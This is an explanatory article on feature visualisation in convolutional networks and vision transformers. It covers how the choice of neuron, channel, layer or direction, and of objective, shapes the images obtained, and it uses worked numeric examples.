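# How the choice of neuron, channel, layer or direction shapes what feature visualisation shows

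## How feature visualisation works and what it can be pointed at

Feature visualisation is a set of techniques for studying artificial neural networks that process images. Such a network turns an image into a result, such as the label "beagle", by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for these computations by adjusting millions of internal settings, called weights, until the results are right. People learn very little from reading the finished weights. In feature visualisation, a researcher instead picks a part of the network, makes or finds an image that the part responds to very strongly, and treats the image as evidence of what the part detects.

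Feature visualisation can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images for the label "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it.

A researcher using feature visualisation first chooses what to maximise. The objective is the number the researcher tries to maximise, and the unit is the part of the network that number comes from. The unit can be as small as a single number inside the network or as large as a whole layer.

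### A layer as a block of numbers

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detectors at every position in the image. Much of the work is on one of them, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which won a 2014 contest in classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection.

It helps to picture the output of a convolutional layer as a three-dimensional block of numbers, as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Two axes give the position in the image, and the third runs over the channels. Each number is an activation, the strength with which one detector responds at one place. Take a layer with 14 rows, 14 columns and 512 channels, a typical size for the middle of InceptionV1. The block then holds 100,352 numbers, and there are several ways to cut it:

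- A neuron is a single cell of the block, one channel at one position.
- A channel is a sheet of 196 cells, one feature detector applied at every position.
- An activation vector is a column of 512 cells, the values of all channels at one position.
- The layer is the whole block.

A channel uses the same set of weights at every position. At each one, the network multiplies the numbers in a small window of the previous layer by those weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The neurons in a channel therefore differ only in where they respond, so a channel that responds to a floppy ear in the top left corner also responds to one in the bottom right.

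Published work uses these terms inconsistently. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and many papers write "neuron" where the objective covers a whole channel. Channels are the more common target, partly because there are fewer of them. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers. That is already more than most people will look through, and each channel contains a separate neuron for every position.

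### Activation space, directions and rotations

An activation vector of 512 numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has 512 axes, one for each channel. A set of axes that can locate every point is called a basis, and the axes defined by the network's channels are the neuron basis. If only one channel responds to an image patch, the patch lies on that channel's axis. Most patches lie between the axes because several channels respond at once.

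A direction is an arrow in this space, or equivalently a list of 512 weights, one per channel. Its score at a given position is the sum of the channel activations there, each multiplied by its channel's weight. This sum is called a dot product. A single channel is the direction with a weight of one on that channel and zero on all others, which is why Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe individual neurons (channels, in the sense above) as basis directions.

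Weights can also be negative. In *Learned Features*, maximising channel 484 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4d produces wheels, and minimising it produces something that seems to have eyes. Directions can also combine channels. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a channel for black-and-white images to a channel for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) argues for looking at combinations by analogy with written English, where the 26 letters are a basis but a person learns more about what the language can express from its words.

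A rotation replaces the axes with new ones while preserving the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them. Suppose that, in a layer with two channels, one image patch gives the activations (3, 4) and another gives (5, 0). We can also describe both patches by their scores on two new directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The patch at (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the first new axis and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0 on the second, so its new coordinates are (5, 0). The patch that was at (5, 0) moves to (3, −4). Both vectors still have length 5, and the angle between them is unchanged.

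This change of axes loses no information, and the next layer, with suitably adjusted weights, would compute exactly what it did before. But it swaps which patch lies on a single axis and which looks like a mixture of two channels. The geometry alone gives no reason to prefer either description, so any reason would have to come from how the network computes or learns.

### The optimisation loop

To make an image for a unit, a researcher holds the trained network's weights fixed and changes the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert use the following method.

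1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Shift, resize and tilt the image slightly at random. Their settings allow shifts of up to 16 pixels, a change of size of up to 5 per cent, a tilt of up to 5 degrees and a further shift of up to 8 pixels.
3. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer and compute the objective, for instance the average activation of one channel.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the objective. This list of sensitivities is the gradient.
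5. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the objective.
6. Go back to step 2. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeat the cycle 2,560 times.

The tilt in step 2 turns the picture itself and has nothing to do with a rotation of activation space. Leaving the random changes aside, Nguyen and colleagues write one round of the loop as

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t),

where x(t) is the image after t rounds, a is the objective and ε is the size of the step. Training uses nearly the same calculation, except that there the images stay fixed and the weights change. One refinement is common. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjust the wave patterns of different frequencies that add up to the image, and not the pixels one by one, and they found that good pictures develop faster this way.

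The loop climbs to a nearby peak of the objective, which may not be the highest. Nguyen and colleagues report that runs starting from different noise still often end in similar images. An optimised image may therefore show only one facet of a unit, meaning one of several distinct kinds of image that activate it.

Without further constraints, the loop produces speckle, because the gradient has strong high-frequency components and because many fine patterns found in no photograph excite a unit. Regularisation is any added constraint or penalty that steers the search towards images structured like natural ones.

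The random shifts and tilts in step 2 are one form of regularisation, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working once the image moves. Another form penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The strongest forms restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can produce. Newer methods use statistics from real images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) keeps the strength of each frequency constant and changes only how the waves line up, while *VITAL* (2025) aligns the optimised image's activations with those of real images.

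A strong regulariser makes it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the regulariser, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge. The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems adds that researchers keep the adjustments that make images more intelligible to themselves, so intelligible images are poor evidence that the network's features are intelligible. A comparison between two kinds of unit is also hard to interpret if the regulariser was tuned separately for each.

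### Top-activating images

A simpler way to get a picture for a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, compute the objective for each one and keep the highest scorers, commonly the top nine. These are the unit's top-activating images. This method needs no regularisation, and it also finds photographs that activate the unit only moderately, which the optimisation loop does not.

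Nguyen and colleagues list several weaknesses of using the photographs that most activate a unit. The collection may lack the most informative images, and the top nine may all show the same facet. Photographs also contain more than one thing, so if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell whether the bird or the branch mattered. Optimised images do better on this last point. Olah and colleagues argue that they establish a causal link, since everything in them is there because it raised the objective. This is true except for whatever the regulariser contributed.

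Optimised images also have the drawback of being far from a network's ordinary use. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the optimisation loop to the image generator Stable Diffusion and drove one channel to an activation of 14.3, when its normal range was 3 to 5. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a trade-off between optimisation and search. Optimisation can yield images unlike anything natural. A search that accepts every image above some threshold tends to return images that barely pass it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

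Optimised images and top-activating photographs can each correct a misreading of the other. The optimised image for channel 143 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images that had to differ from one another, and some of these had no eyes. One of the top-activating photographs showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The researchers concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur.

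Optimised images can also reveal what a direction's top-activating photographs have in common. Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions out of a large set. The photographs that activated it most shared no object or texture. The optimised images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the photographs had the same diagonal layout.

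### Origins, and the question of the unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the optimisation loop and called it activation maximisation. They worked with small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. Most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, but this was no longer true with 20 × 20 pixel patches. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, then at Google, applied the loop to a whole layer and started it from a photograph, so that a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became a detailed bird. Google released the code as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around it, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recount in a blog post. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out the choice of objectives and regularisers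 systematically and published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet. The loop has changed little since then, but researchers have applied it to new targets. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to vision transformers, a newer type of network without convolutional layers. *SALVE* (2025) and *Probing the Probes* (2025) use it to visualise a direction computed from activations or from labelled examples, rather than a channel.

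DeepDream pictures are full of animals, which Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed to the network being trained mostly on images of animals. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, and they develop many dog detectors as a result. *Learned Features* reports that in VGG, another network trained on ImageNet, 95 channels count as dog detectors by a common test, 91 of them in a single layer. Visualisations of channels from that layer will often show dogs, and to that extent the dogs reflect what the network has learned.

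The choice of unit also affects the picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran feature visualisation on two kinds of target in the same layer of Stable Diffusion. A channel gave a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, while directions from a sparse autoencoder gave recognisable human figures and roses. They had tuned the regularisation separately for each kind of target, so the unit was not the only thing that differed. Every layer also contains endless directions that no channel represents, such as one midway between a channel for dogs and a channel for wheels, and feature visualisation will produce a picture for any of them. A picture of dog faces may therefore partly reflect the unit someone chose, as well as the network.

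## What each objective rewards

The images that score highest for a unit depend on how the objective turns a block of activations into one number. For the same channel, an objective that counts only the strongest response can give the highest scores to different images than one that counts every response equally.

In the formulas below, h[x,y,z] is the activation of channel z at position (x, y), h[x,y] is the whole activation vector at that position, and N is the number of positions. To change the image, the optimisation loop needs the gradient of the objective O with respect to each pixel. The chain rule of calculus gives

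∂O/∂pixel = Σ ∂O/∂h[x,y,z] · ∂h[x,y,z]/∂pixel,

where the sum Σ runs over every cell of the block. The network alone determines ∂h/∂pixel, the effect of a pixel on an activation. The objective supplies ∂O/∂h, a weight for each cell that sets how hard the loop pushes that activation up or down. So we can compare objectives by comparing these weights.

| Objective | Formula | Weight on each activation (∂O/∂h) |
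|---|---|---|
| One neuron | h[x,y,z] | 1 on that cell, 0 on all others |
| Channel, spatial average | (1/N) Σ h[x,y,z] over positions | 1/N on every cell of the channel |
| Channel, spatial maximum | largest h[x,y,z] over positions | 1 on the channel's strongest cell, 0 on all others |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Σ h[x,y,z]² over all cells | 2h[x,y,z] on every cell |
| Direction v, one position | h[x,y] · v | v at that position, 0 elsewhere |
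| Direction v, averaged | (1/N) Σ h[x,y] · v over positions | v/N at every position |
| Direction v, weighted by cosine | (h[x,y] · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h[x,y]‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ | (n+1) cosⁿθ · v − n cosⁿ⁺¹θ · h[x,y]/‖h[x,y]‖ at that position |

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, θ is the angle between h[x,y] and v, and the last gradient assumes that v has length 1. The list of neuron, channel and layer objectives comes from *Feature Visualization*. Lucent's documentation page *Native Objectives* describes the channel objective as an average over positions. Lucent is a PyTorch version of Lucid, the library that grew out of DeepDream.

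A very small layer is enough to show how much the choice matters. Suppose it has four positions and two channels, and three images produce these activations:

- Image P: channel 1 is (8, 0, 0, 0) and channel 2 is (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Image Q: channel 1 is (3, 3, 3, 3) and channel 2 is (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Image R: channel 1 is (2, 2, 2, 2) and channel 2 is (5, 5, 5, 5).

| Objective | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
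| Channel 1, first position | 8 | 3 | 2 | P |
| Channel 1, average | 2 | 3 | 2 | Q |
| Channel 1, maximum | 8 | 3 | 2 | P |
| Layer, sum of squares | 64 | 36 | 116 | R |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2, average | 1.41 | 2.12 | 4.95 | R |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2, average | 1.41 | 2.12 | −2.12 | Q |

Each image wins twice, although the network and its activations are the same in every row.

### One position, the average and the maximum

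Image P scores highest on the single-neuron objective because it has one very strong response at that neuron's position. Only the pixels that feed into the neuron can change the score, so the optimisation loop builds one pattern there, and the objective doesn't reward patterns elsewhere. Lucent uses the central position unless the user specifies another, so the pattern appears in the middle of the image.

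The channel objective averages activation over all positions, so optimisation gives each position equal weight. Since a channel responds to the same pattern wherever it appears, repeating the pattern across the image raises the score. The Lucent documentation predicts this effect from how convolutional networks work, but has no pictures to confirm it. The effect affects much of the published evidence, since most images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective.

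The effect is larger in a layer of realistic size. In a channel with 196 positions, a single response of 8 with zeros elsewhere averages about 0.04, which is less than the average from a response of 0.05 at every position. A photograph with one clear example of an object can therefore rank below a texture that resembles the object slightly all over. Someone who sees only the top-ranked images may conclude that the channel detects a texture.

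The maximum also rewards a single strong response, but it doesn't fix the location. Each optimisation step targets only the position with the strongest response, which usually keeps that position strongest, so the starting noise strongly influences where the pattern appears. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares the maximum with the sum for selecting photographs. The sum ranks images of equal size exactly as the average does, and it tends to select photographs that show the channel's concept in several places. The maximum selects photographs with a strong, localised response, which can be harder to interpret because only a small region may show the concept.

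A sum counts negative activations, so a photograph can contain exactly what the channel detects and still score poorly because other regions lower the total. This can't happen if the researcher reads the activations after the network has replaced negative values with zero. But those activations are harder to optimise, because a cell stuck at zero passes no gradient back to the image. Lucid's introductory tutorial uses the values from before the replacement.

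*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) instead sums the squares of one channel's activations. On channel 1, P again scores highest, with 64 against 36 for Q and 16 for R. Squaring gives strong cells more weight than weak ones, so the result is less like the average and more like the maximum. Objectives in two papers can therefore both be described as visualising a channel but reward different images.

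Repetition in a picture can come from averaging inside the network as well as from averaging in the objective. A network's class scores, called logits before the network converts them into probabilities, often include an average over positions. InceptionV1, for example, averages its last convolutional layer over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the channels for each class. Apart from a constant, a class logit there is the averaged direction objective, with the class's weights as v. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised logits in three convolutional networks and found clusters of repeated ladybirds and butterflies in one of them, MobileNet, which they attributed to its reliance on local features. All three networks average over positions before the logits, so averaging could explain why repetition raises a logit, but not why MobileNet showed more repetition than the other two.

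Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar result in CaffeNet, which has no such average before its output. Images for the class "bell pepper" often showed several scattered fragments of pepper instead of one whole vegetable. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. Or adding another fragment may be easier for the optimisation loop than coordinating distant pixels into one object.

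*VITAL* drops maximisation to avoid repeated patterns. The method takes a set of real reference images, sorts each channel's activations from lowest to highest, and adjusts the new image until its sorted activations resemble those of the references. If a reference has the activations (8, 0, 0, 0), an image with (0, 8, 0, 0) matches it perfectly, since sorting discards position. An image with (3, 3, 3, 3) doesn't match, although its average is higher. The new image therefore repeats a pattern only as much as the references do. But to visualise a unit inside the network, the method uses the image crops with the highest average activation as references, so the average still affects the result.

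### The layer objective and rotation

In the layer objective, the weight on each activation is twice that activation. At each position of image R, the loop pushes channel 1 with a weight of 4 and channel 2 with a weight of 10. A cell at zero gets no push. Each round of the loop therefore works like a round of the direction objective with v set to the current activation vector. Mordvintsev and colleagues summarised the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The starting photograph has so much influence on a DeepDream picture because the push depends on what is already active.

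*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook with Google's original code, describes the objective as the length of the layer's activations and sets the weights equal to h. The gradients of the length, its square and half its square differ only in size. The code divides the gradient by its average size at every step, so all three produce the same changes to the image.

Squaring also favours subjects that excite many channels at once. Ten channels with an activation of 3 contribute 90, while one channel with an activation of 9 contributes 81. A dog-like shape can activate many of an ImageNet network's dog detectors together. The layer objective adds up the squares of their activations, which may partly explain why DeepDream pictures contain so many dogs.

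The layer objective has another property that matters for the choice of unit. A rotation of activation space leaves it unchanged. Let U be the matrix that performs the rotation, so that every activation vector h becomes Uh. Because a rotation preserves lengths, UᵀU = I, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing. Then

‖Uh[x,y]‖² = h[x,y]ᵀ UᵀU h[x,y] = h[x,y]ᵀ h[x,y] = ‖h[x,y]‖², and so

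Σ ‖Uh[x,y]‖² = Σ ‖h[x,y]‖², summed over positions.

We can check this on the three images by using (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as the new axes. The first activation vector of P changes from (8, 0) to (5.66, 5.66), and the sum of squares is still 64. Each vector of R changes from (2, 5) to (4.95, −2.12), and the sum of squares over all of R's vectors is still 116.

The rotation doesn't change any image's score, so it doesn't change the gradient with respect to the pixels either. With the same starting image and the same random shifts, the loop would produce exactly the same picture. We therefore can't tell from a DeepDream picture whether concepts line up with individual channels or with combinations of them.

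The channel objective, by contrast, depends on the choice of axes. The average of channel 1 selects image Q in the original axes but image R in the new ones, where channel 1 is the direction (1, 1)/√2. A suitable rotation can make any direction channel 1. We can therefore learn about the network from a complete set of channel pictures only if the network's own axes have some special significance.

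The proof applies to activations that the network has already computed. The layer objective doesn't depend on the axes, but the network can still treat them differently from other directions, for instance when it replaces negative totals with zero separately in each channel.

Not every program called DeepDream has this property. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), written for the Keras library, adds up squared activations from four layers, giving later layers more weight and leaving out a border two cells wide. Rotating each of the four layers separately would leave that score unchanged. The tutorial for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, maximises the plain average of all activations in a layer. This amounts to choosing the direction in which every channel has the same weight, and that direction depends on the axes. In the example, the average is 1 for P, 1.5 for Q and 3.5 for R. After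 the rotation, it is 1.41, 2.12 and 1.41, so the winner changes from R to Q.

### Directions and the cosine term

A direction objective is linear, which means that its weights stay the same however the activations change. When the direction v lies along one channel's axis, this is the neuron or channel objective. Rotating v and the activation vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so the objective depends on which direction a researcher chooses, and the axes matter only if they influenced that choice.

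The target direction can come from an actual image. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* includes an option to use a second photograph, for example of flowers, as a guide. The code records the guide's activation vectors. For each position in the new image, it finds the guide vector that has the largest dot product with the activations there and pushes them towards it. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* suggests this as a way to get more variety, since the plain layer objective tends to produce some patterns more often than others.

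Researchers can also add channels together. In the Lucid tutorial, the objective for channel 476 of layer mixed4a (which the tutorial calls a neuron) reached about 1,151 after 512 steps, and the objective for channel 465 reached about 1,785. Maximising the sum of the two gave about 2,312, well below 2,936, the sum of the separate results. These are single runs, but they suggest that one image cannot fully maximise both channels.

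A high score doesn't guarantee a readable picture either. Without random shifts and other changes to the image, channel 476 reached about 2,420, roughly twice its usual score, but the loop tends to produce noise under those conditions. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* also reports a trade-off between logit size and image plausibility. Ranking objectives by how high their scores go therefore makes little sense.

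With the plain dot product, a long activation vector can score well even when it points in a different direction from the target. Suppose the target direction is (1, 1)/√2, at the first position only. Image P has the activation vector (8, 0) there, at 45 degrees to the target, and scores 5.66. Image R has the vector (2, 5), which is shorter but much closer to the target direction, and scores 4.95. P scores higher even though it doesn't activate channel 2 at all and the direction is meant to represent both channels equally.

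*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* deals with this by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The objective becomes

(h[x,y] · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h[x,y]‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h[x,y] · v) cosⁿθ when v has length 1.

With n = 1, image P's score falls to 4.00 and R's to 4.55, so R now scores higher. With n = 4, P scores 1.41 and R scores 3.53.

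For image P, the gradient of the plain dot product gives both channels the same weight, 0.71, so channel 1 keeps growing even though it is already too strong for the target direction. With n = 1, the gradient of the cosine-weighted objective gives channel 1 a weight of 0.5 and channel 2 a weight of 1, which turns the activation vector towards the target as it grows. Once the two line up, the gradient is v, the same as for the plain dot product. When n is odd, the objective raises the dot product to an even power, n + 1, which removes the minus sign from a negative dot product. Vectors that point the opposite way then get positive scores unless the code rules them out.

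*Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) explains why maximising the cosine alone isn't enough. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the activation vector, so an image that barely activates the network can get a perfect score.

Hamblin and colleagues used the combined objective with n = 4 to find out which mixtures of two units' activations are possible in InceptionV1. For each pair of units, they optimised images for 60 evenly spaced directions in the plane of the two activations, with five random starts per direction. In one early-layer pair, the units respond to stripes with opposite orientations. Photographs rarely activated both units, and optimisation could hardly do it either. Other pairs were just as rarely active together in photographs, yet optimisation produced images that activated both. A researcher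 can specify any direction as a list of weights, but there may be no image that activates the network strongly in that direction, and the visualisation will then show only the closest match the optimisation could find.

"Activation Atlas" reports that whitening also helps, though the reason isn't fully understood. Whitening rescales activation space so that activations vary equally in all directions and are no longer correlated. Unlike a rotation, this changes lengths and angles, so it can change which image comes closest to a given direction.

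### Other units and other images

The channel objectives above don't measure activity in the rest of the layer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that maximising one unit can raise others in the same layer even higher. An image optimised for the class "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two animals look alike. The image may therefore not show anything unique to the hartebeest unit.

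They propose a contrastive objective, which rewards a unit for being the most active in its layer. For unit i with activation aᵢ, the objective is the softmax

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ),

or its logarithm, where the sum runs over all units in the layer. The logarithm has a gradient of 1 − sᵢ on the chosen unit and −sⱼ on every other unit j, so the strongest competitors get the strongest push downwards. If we take channel 1 at the first position, image P scores 0.9997, Q scores 0.95 and R only 0.05, because channel 2 is more active in R.

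The softmax depends only on the differences between activations, so (3, 0) scores the same as (103, 100), and the loop can increase the score by lowering the other activations instead of raising the target. *Feature Visualization* describes this problem for class probabilities, which come from the same formula. The easiest way to make a class more probable is often to make the alternatives less likely, and maximising logits gave better-looking images. The article also mentions another possible explanation, that the softmax is harder to optimise. The gradient of sᵢ itself nearly vanishes when sᵢ is close to zero, which gives this explanation some support. But a reformulation meant to make the optimisation easier seemed no better than maximising the raw probabilities.

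Suppressing the other channels is more limited in a hidden layer where activations never fall below zero. In a layer with 512 channels, the chosen channel has to reach about 6.2 before its softmax passes one half, even if all the others are at zero.

Contrastive objectives also reward different features from plain ones. A contrastive image of a hartebeest emphasises what separates it from an impala and may leave out features that the two animals share, even though the hartebeest unit responds to them. The softmax also depends on the choice of axes, because it penalises activity in the network's other channels. Cosine weighting penalises activity in every direction at right angles to v, whatever the axes are.

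An objective can also take the network's output into account. Achtibat and colleagues rank photographs by a unit's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to a particular prediction, instead of by its activation. They studied several channels in VGG-16 that responded to a watermark on photographs of safes. The photographs that activated these channels most strongly suggested that they detect white strokes, but those with the highest relevance showed that the network mainly used them to detect written characters. For the class "puma", one of these channels helped to recognise whiskers.

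*Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and penalises similarity between them, to show more than one facet of a unit. For each image, the method records how strongly every pair of channels is active at the same positions, Gᵢⱼ = Σ h[x,y,i] h[x,y,j]. It subtracts the cosine similarity between these tables from the score for every pair of images. For one channel in layer mixed5a, this produced several types of ball. The penalty can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, because any difference between the images improves the score.

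### The same objectives in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. Patches correspond to positions in a convolutional layer, and entries in the list to channels. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used the sum of one entry over all patches as their objective, which is the channel average without dividing by N.

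With this objective, Ghiasi and colleagues obtained readable images from entries of the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. Each block of the network also has an attention layer, which exchanges information between patches using lists called keys, queries and values. Entries of these lists gave mostly fine, high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. In the main network they studied, the feed-forward layer has 3,072 entries per patch, while the keys, queries and values have 768 each. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the shorter lists have to pack several concepts into each entry.

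This is good evidence that the choice of unit matters, since the network and the form of the objective were the same. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers judged readability by eye and the two kinds of list differ in more than length. The network passes each feed-forward entry separately through a nonlinear function, but not the entries of keys, queries and values.

More recent work has mostly kept the objective fixed and varied something else. Zhu and Cangelosi combined a transformer entry's activations over all patches, as Ghiasi and colleagues did, and compared the pictures with those from convolutional networks. For class logits, the transformer's pictures were more diffuse, with no clear spatial boundaries. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* applies one regulariser to logits, channels and learned directions,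 but it uses numerical comparisons to test parts of the method, not to compare the three kinds of unit.

The difference between maximising one position and maximising an average also changes with depth in a transformer. In principle, information from any patch can reach any other, so a single patch could respond to something on the far side of the image. But Ghiasi and colleagues found that activations stay local in all but the last block. One entry that seemed to detect gravel was active on the patches with gravel and inactive on the lizard sitting there. In the last block, activations spread almost evenly over the image. The network normally classifies an image from a separate summary list, and is 84.20 per cent accurate. When they applied the same classifier to single patches from the last block, accuracy still averaged 75.75 per cent. Maximising one patch and maximising the average should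 therefore give more similar pictures in the last block than in earlier ones.

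## What the pictures show when judged by eye

We can learn about a network from a complete set of channel pictures only if the network's own axes are special. The earliest check was to make pictures for channels and for arbitrary directions and compare them by eye. This takes little effort and has produced surprises, but the results depend heavily on who judges the pictures and which ones they publish.

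### Random directions in 2013

Early researchers usually inspected a hidden layer one unit at a time, which assumes that the units are a good set of axes for finding meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found which images outside the training set most strongly activated single units, and then which most strongly activated random directions.

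Szegedy and colleagues ran both searches on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. For example, the digits for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. In the high layers, they argued, meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. They compared this with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, where the individual coordinates are also unlikely to mean anything.

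The evidence for this conclusion is a few rows of images with captions. The researchers knew which rows came from units and which from random directions, and they didn't ask anyone to rate the rows blind. They wrote that any random direction gives similarly interpretable images, but they didn't report how many directions they tried or how many gave images that couldn't be interpreted.

The captions are also very flexible. One describes a unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and another uses a similar "or" for a random direction. Several of the MNIST rows consist almost entirely of one digit. With only ten digits, any direction that favours one of them will produce a row that looks consistent, and a viewer can name whichever stroke the images share. AlexNet is a harder test because ImageNet has a thousand classes, but the researchers judged those rows themselves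 too.

### An illustration: why a random direction can look meaningful

Even a fair, blind comparison of top images might have found little difference. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

In a layer with 256 channels, a random direction of length 1 has weights whose squares add up to 1. A typical weight is therefore about 1/16, or 0.06, and may be positive or negative. The largest positive weight is usually about 0.17. In this example, each channel is quiet most of the time and occasionally very active. On ordinary photographs, each channel varies by about 1 around its average. If the channels vary independently, the direction's score also varies by about 1, because the squared weights add up to 1. But each channel responds most strongly to one concept, and a photograph of that concept raises its activation to 50.

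| Channel that the photograph drives to 50 | Its weight in the random direction | What it adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the largest weight | 0.17 | about 9 |
| The one with the second-largest weight | 0.16 | about 8 |
| One with a typical positive weight | 0.06 | about 3 |
| None | – | 0 |

Suppose the channel with the largest weight detects dog faces, and 50 of the 50,000 photographs in a collection show a dog's face. If no other channel fires strongly, those 50 score about 9, give or take 1. Background variation alone rarely raises a score much above 4, even in a collection this large. The nine highest-scoring photographs therefore all show dog faces, even though the direction is random and the dog-face channel accounts for only about 3 per cent of its squared length.

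If every channel has 50 photographs of its own, the channel with the second-largest weight is only about one point behind the leading channel, so one or two of its photographs will typically reach the top nine. The viewer then sees seven or eight dog faces and perhaps a wheel, and may well call the direction a dog direction.

We would therefore expect a random direction to give a coherent row of top images if the concepts lined up with the channels. We would expect the same if they lined up with some other set of directions, because a random direction would then pick up whichever of those was closest. The rows that Szegedy and colleagues published fit both possibilities, so they don't show that meaning belongs to the space rather than to the units.

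Photographs with middling scores would be more informative. In the example, a dog face that activates its channel to only 17 is still far above that channel's background. On the random direction, it scores about 3, the same as a photograph that fully activates any one of the channels with a typical positive weight. A viewer who looked further down that direction's ranking would therefore see a mixture of dozens of concepts. Szegedy and colleagues warned that looking at top images explains a network's behaviour only on a particular subset of its inputs.

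Optimisation also makes the two kinds of unit easier to tell apart. A photograph contains only a few things, but optimisation can add anything that raises the score, and about half of the 256 channels have positive weights. It pushes the dog channel almost three times as hard as a typical one, but it also pushes the other channels with positive weights. So the optimised image for a random direction may look more mixed than its top-activating photographs.

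### Combining, blending and reversing channels

Four years later, *Feature Visualization* revisited the comparison, using optimised images as well as photographs. Random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than channels did, which agrees with the gap that another group measured in the same year by rotating the axes. The article shows random directions from four layers, from mixed3a near the start to mixed5a near the end, which the caption describes as "hand-picked for interpretability". These examples show that some random directions are interpretable, but the claim about how often rests on the researchers' experience, for which they gave no figures.

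How channels compare with random directions may also depend on the layer. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes channels in layer 5a that respond to candles, brass instruments and traffic lights. In layer 5b, the last one, the pictures are "mostly nonsensical collages", and the channels no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. Szegedy and colleagues drew their conclusion about high layers. If channels there are hard to interpret, random directions can easily match them, and the same comparison in lower layers could give a different result.

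A direction can also be built from readable channels instead of chosen at random. In *Feature Visualization*, adding two channels produced the black-and-white mosaic, which looks like a sensible combination of the two. The article compares this to arithmetic with word vectors, where adding and subtracting the vectors for words can give the vector for a related word. The mosaic is good evidence that a direction between two axes can have a clear meaning. But it is no evidence against the channels as axes and, if anything, depends on them, because the researchers started from two channels whose meanings they already knew.

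Images that gradually blend two channels are harder to interpret. *Feature Visualization* shows a series in which the objective shifts step by step from channel 476 to channel 460 of layer mixed4a. To make the series look better, the researchers had the images share part of their underlying description and rewarded them for producing similar activations in lower layers, which partly explains why the series looks smooth. They also noted that such a series covers only a handful of directions, while hundreds interact in a real layer, and that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful ones.

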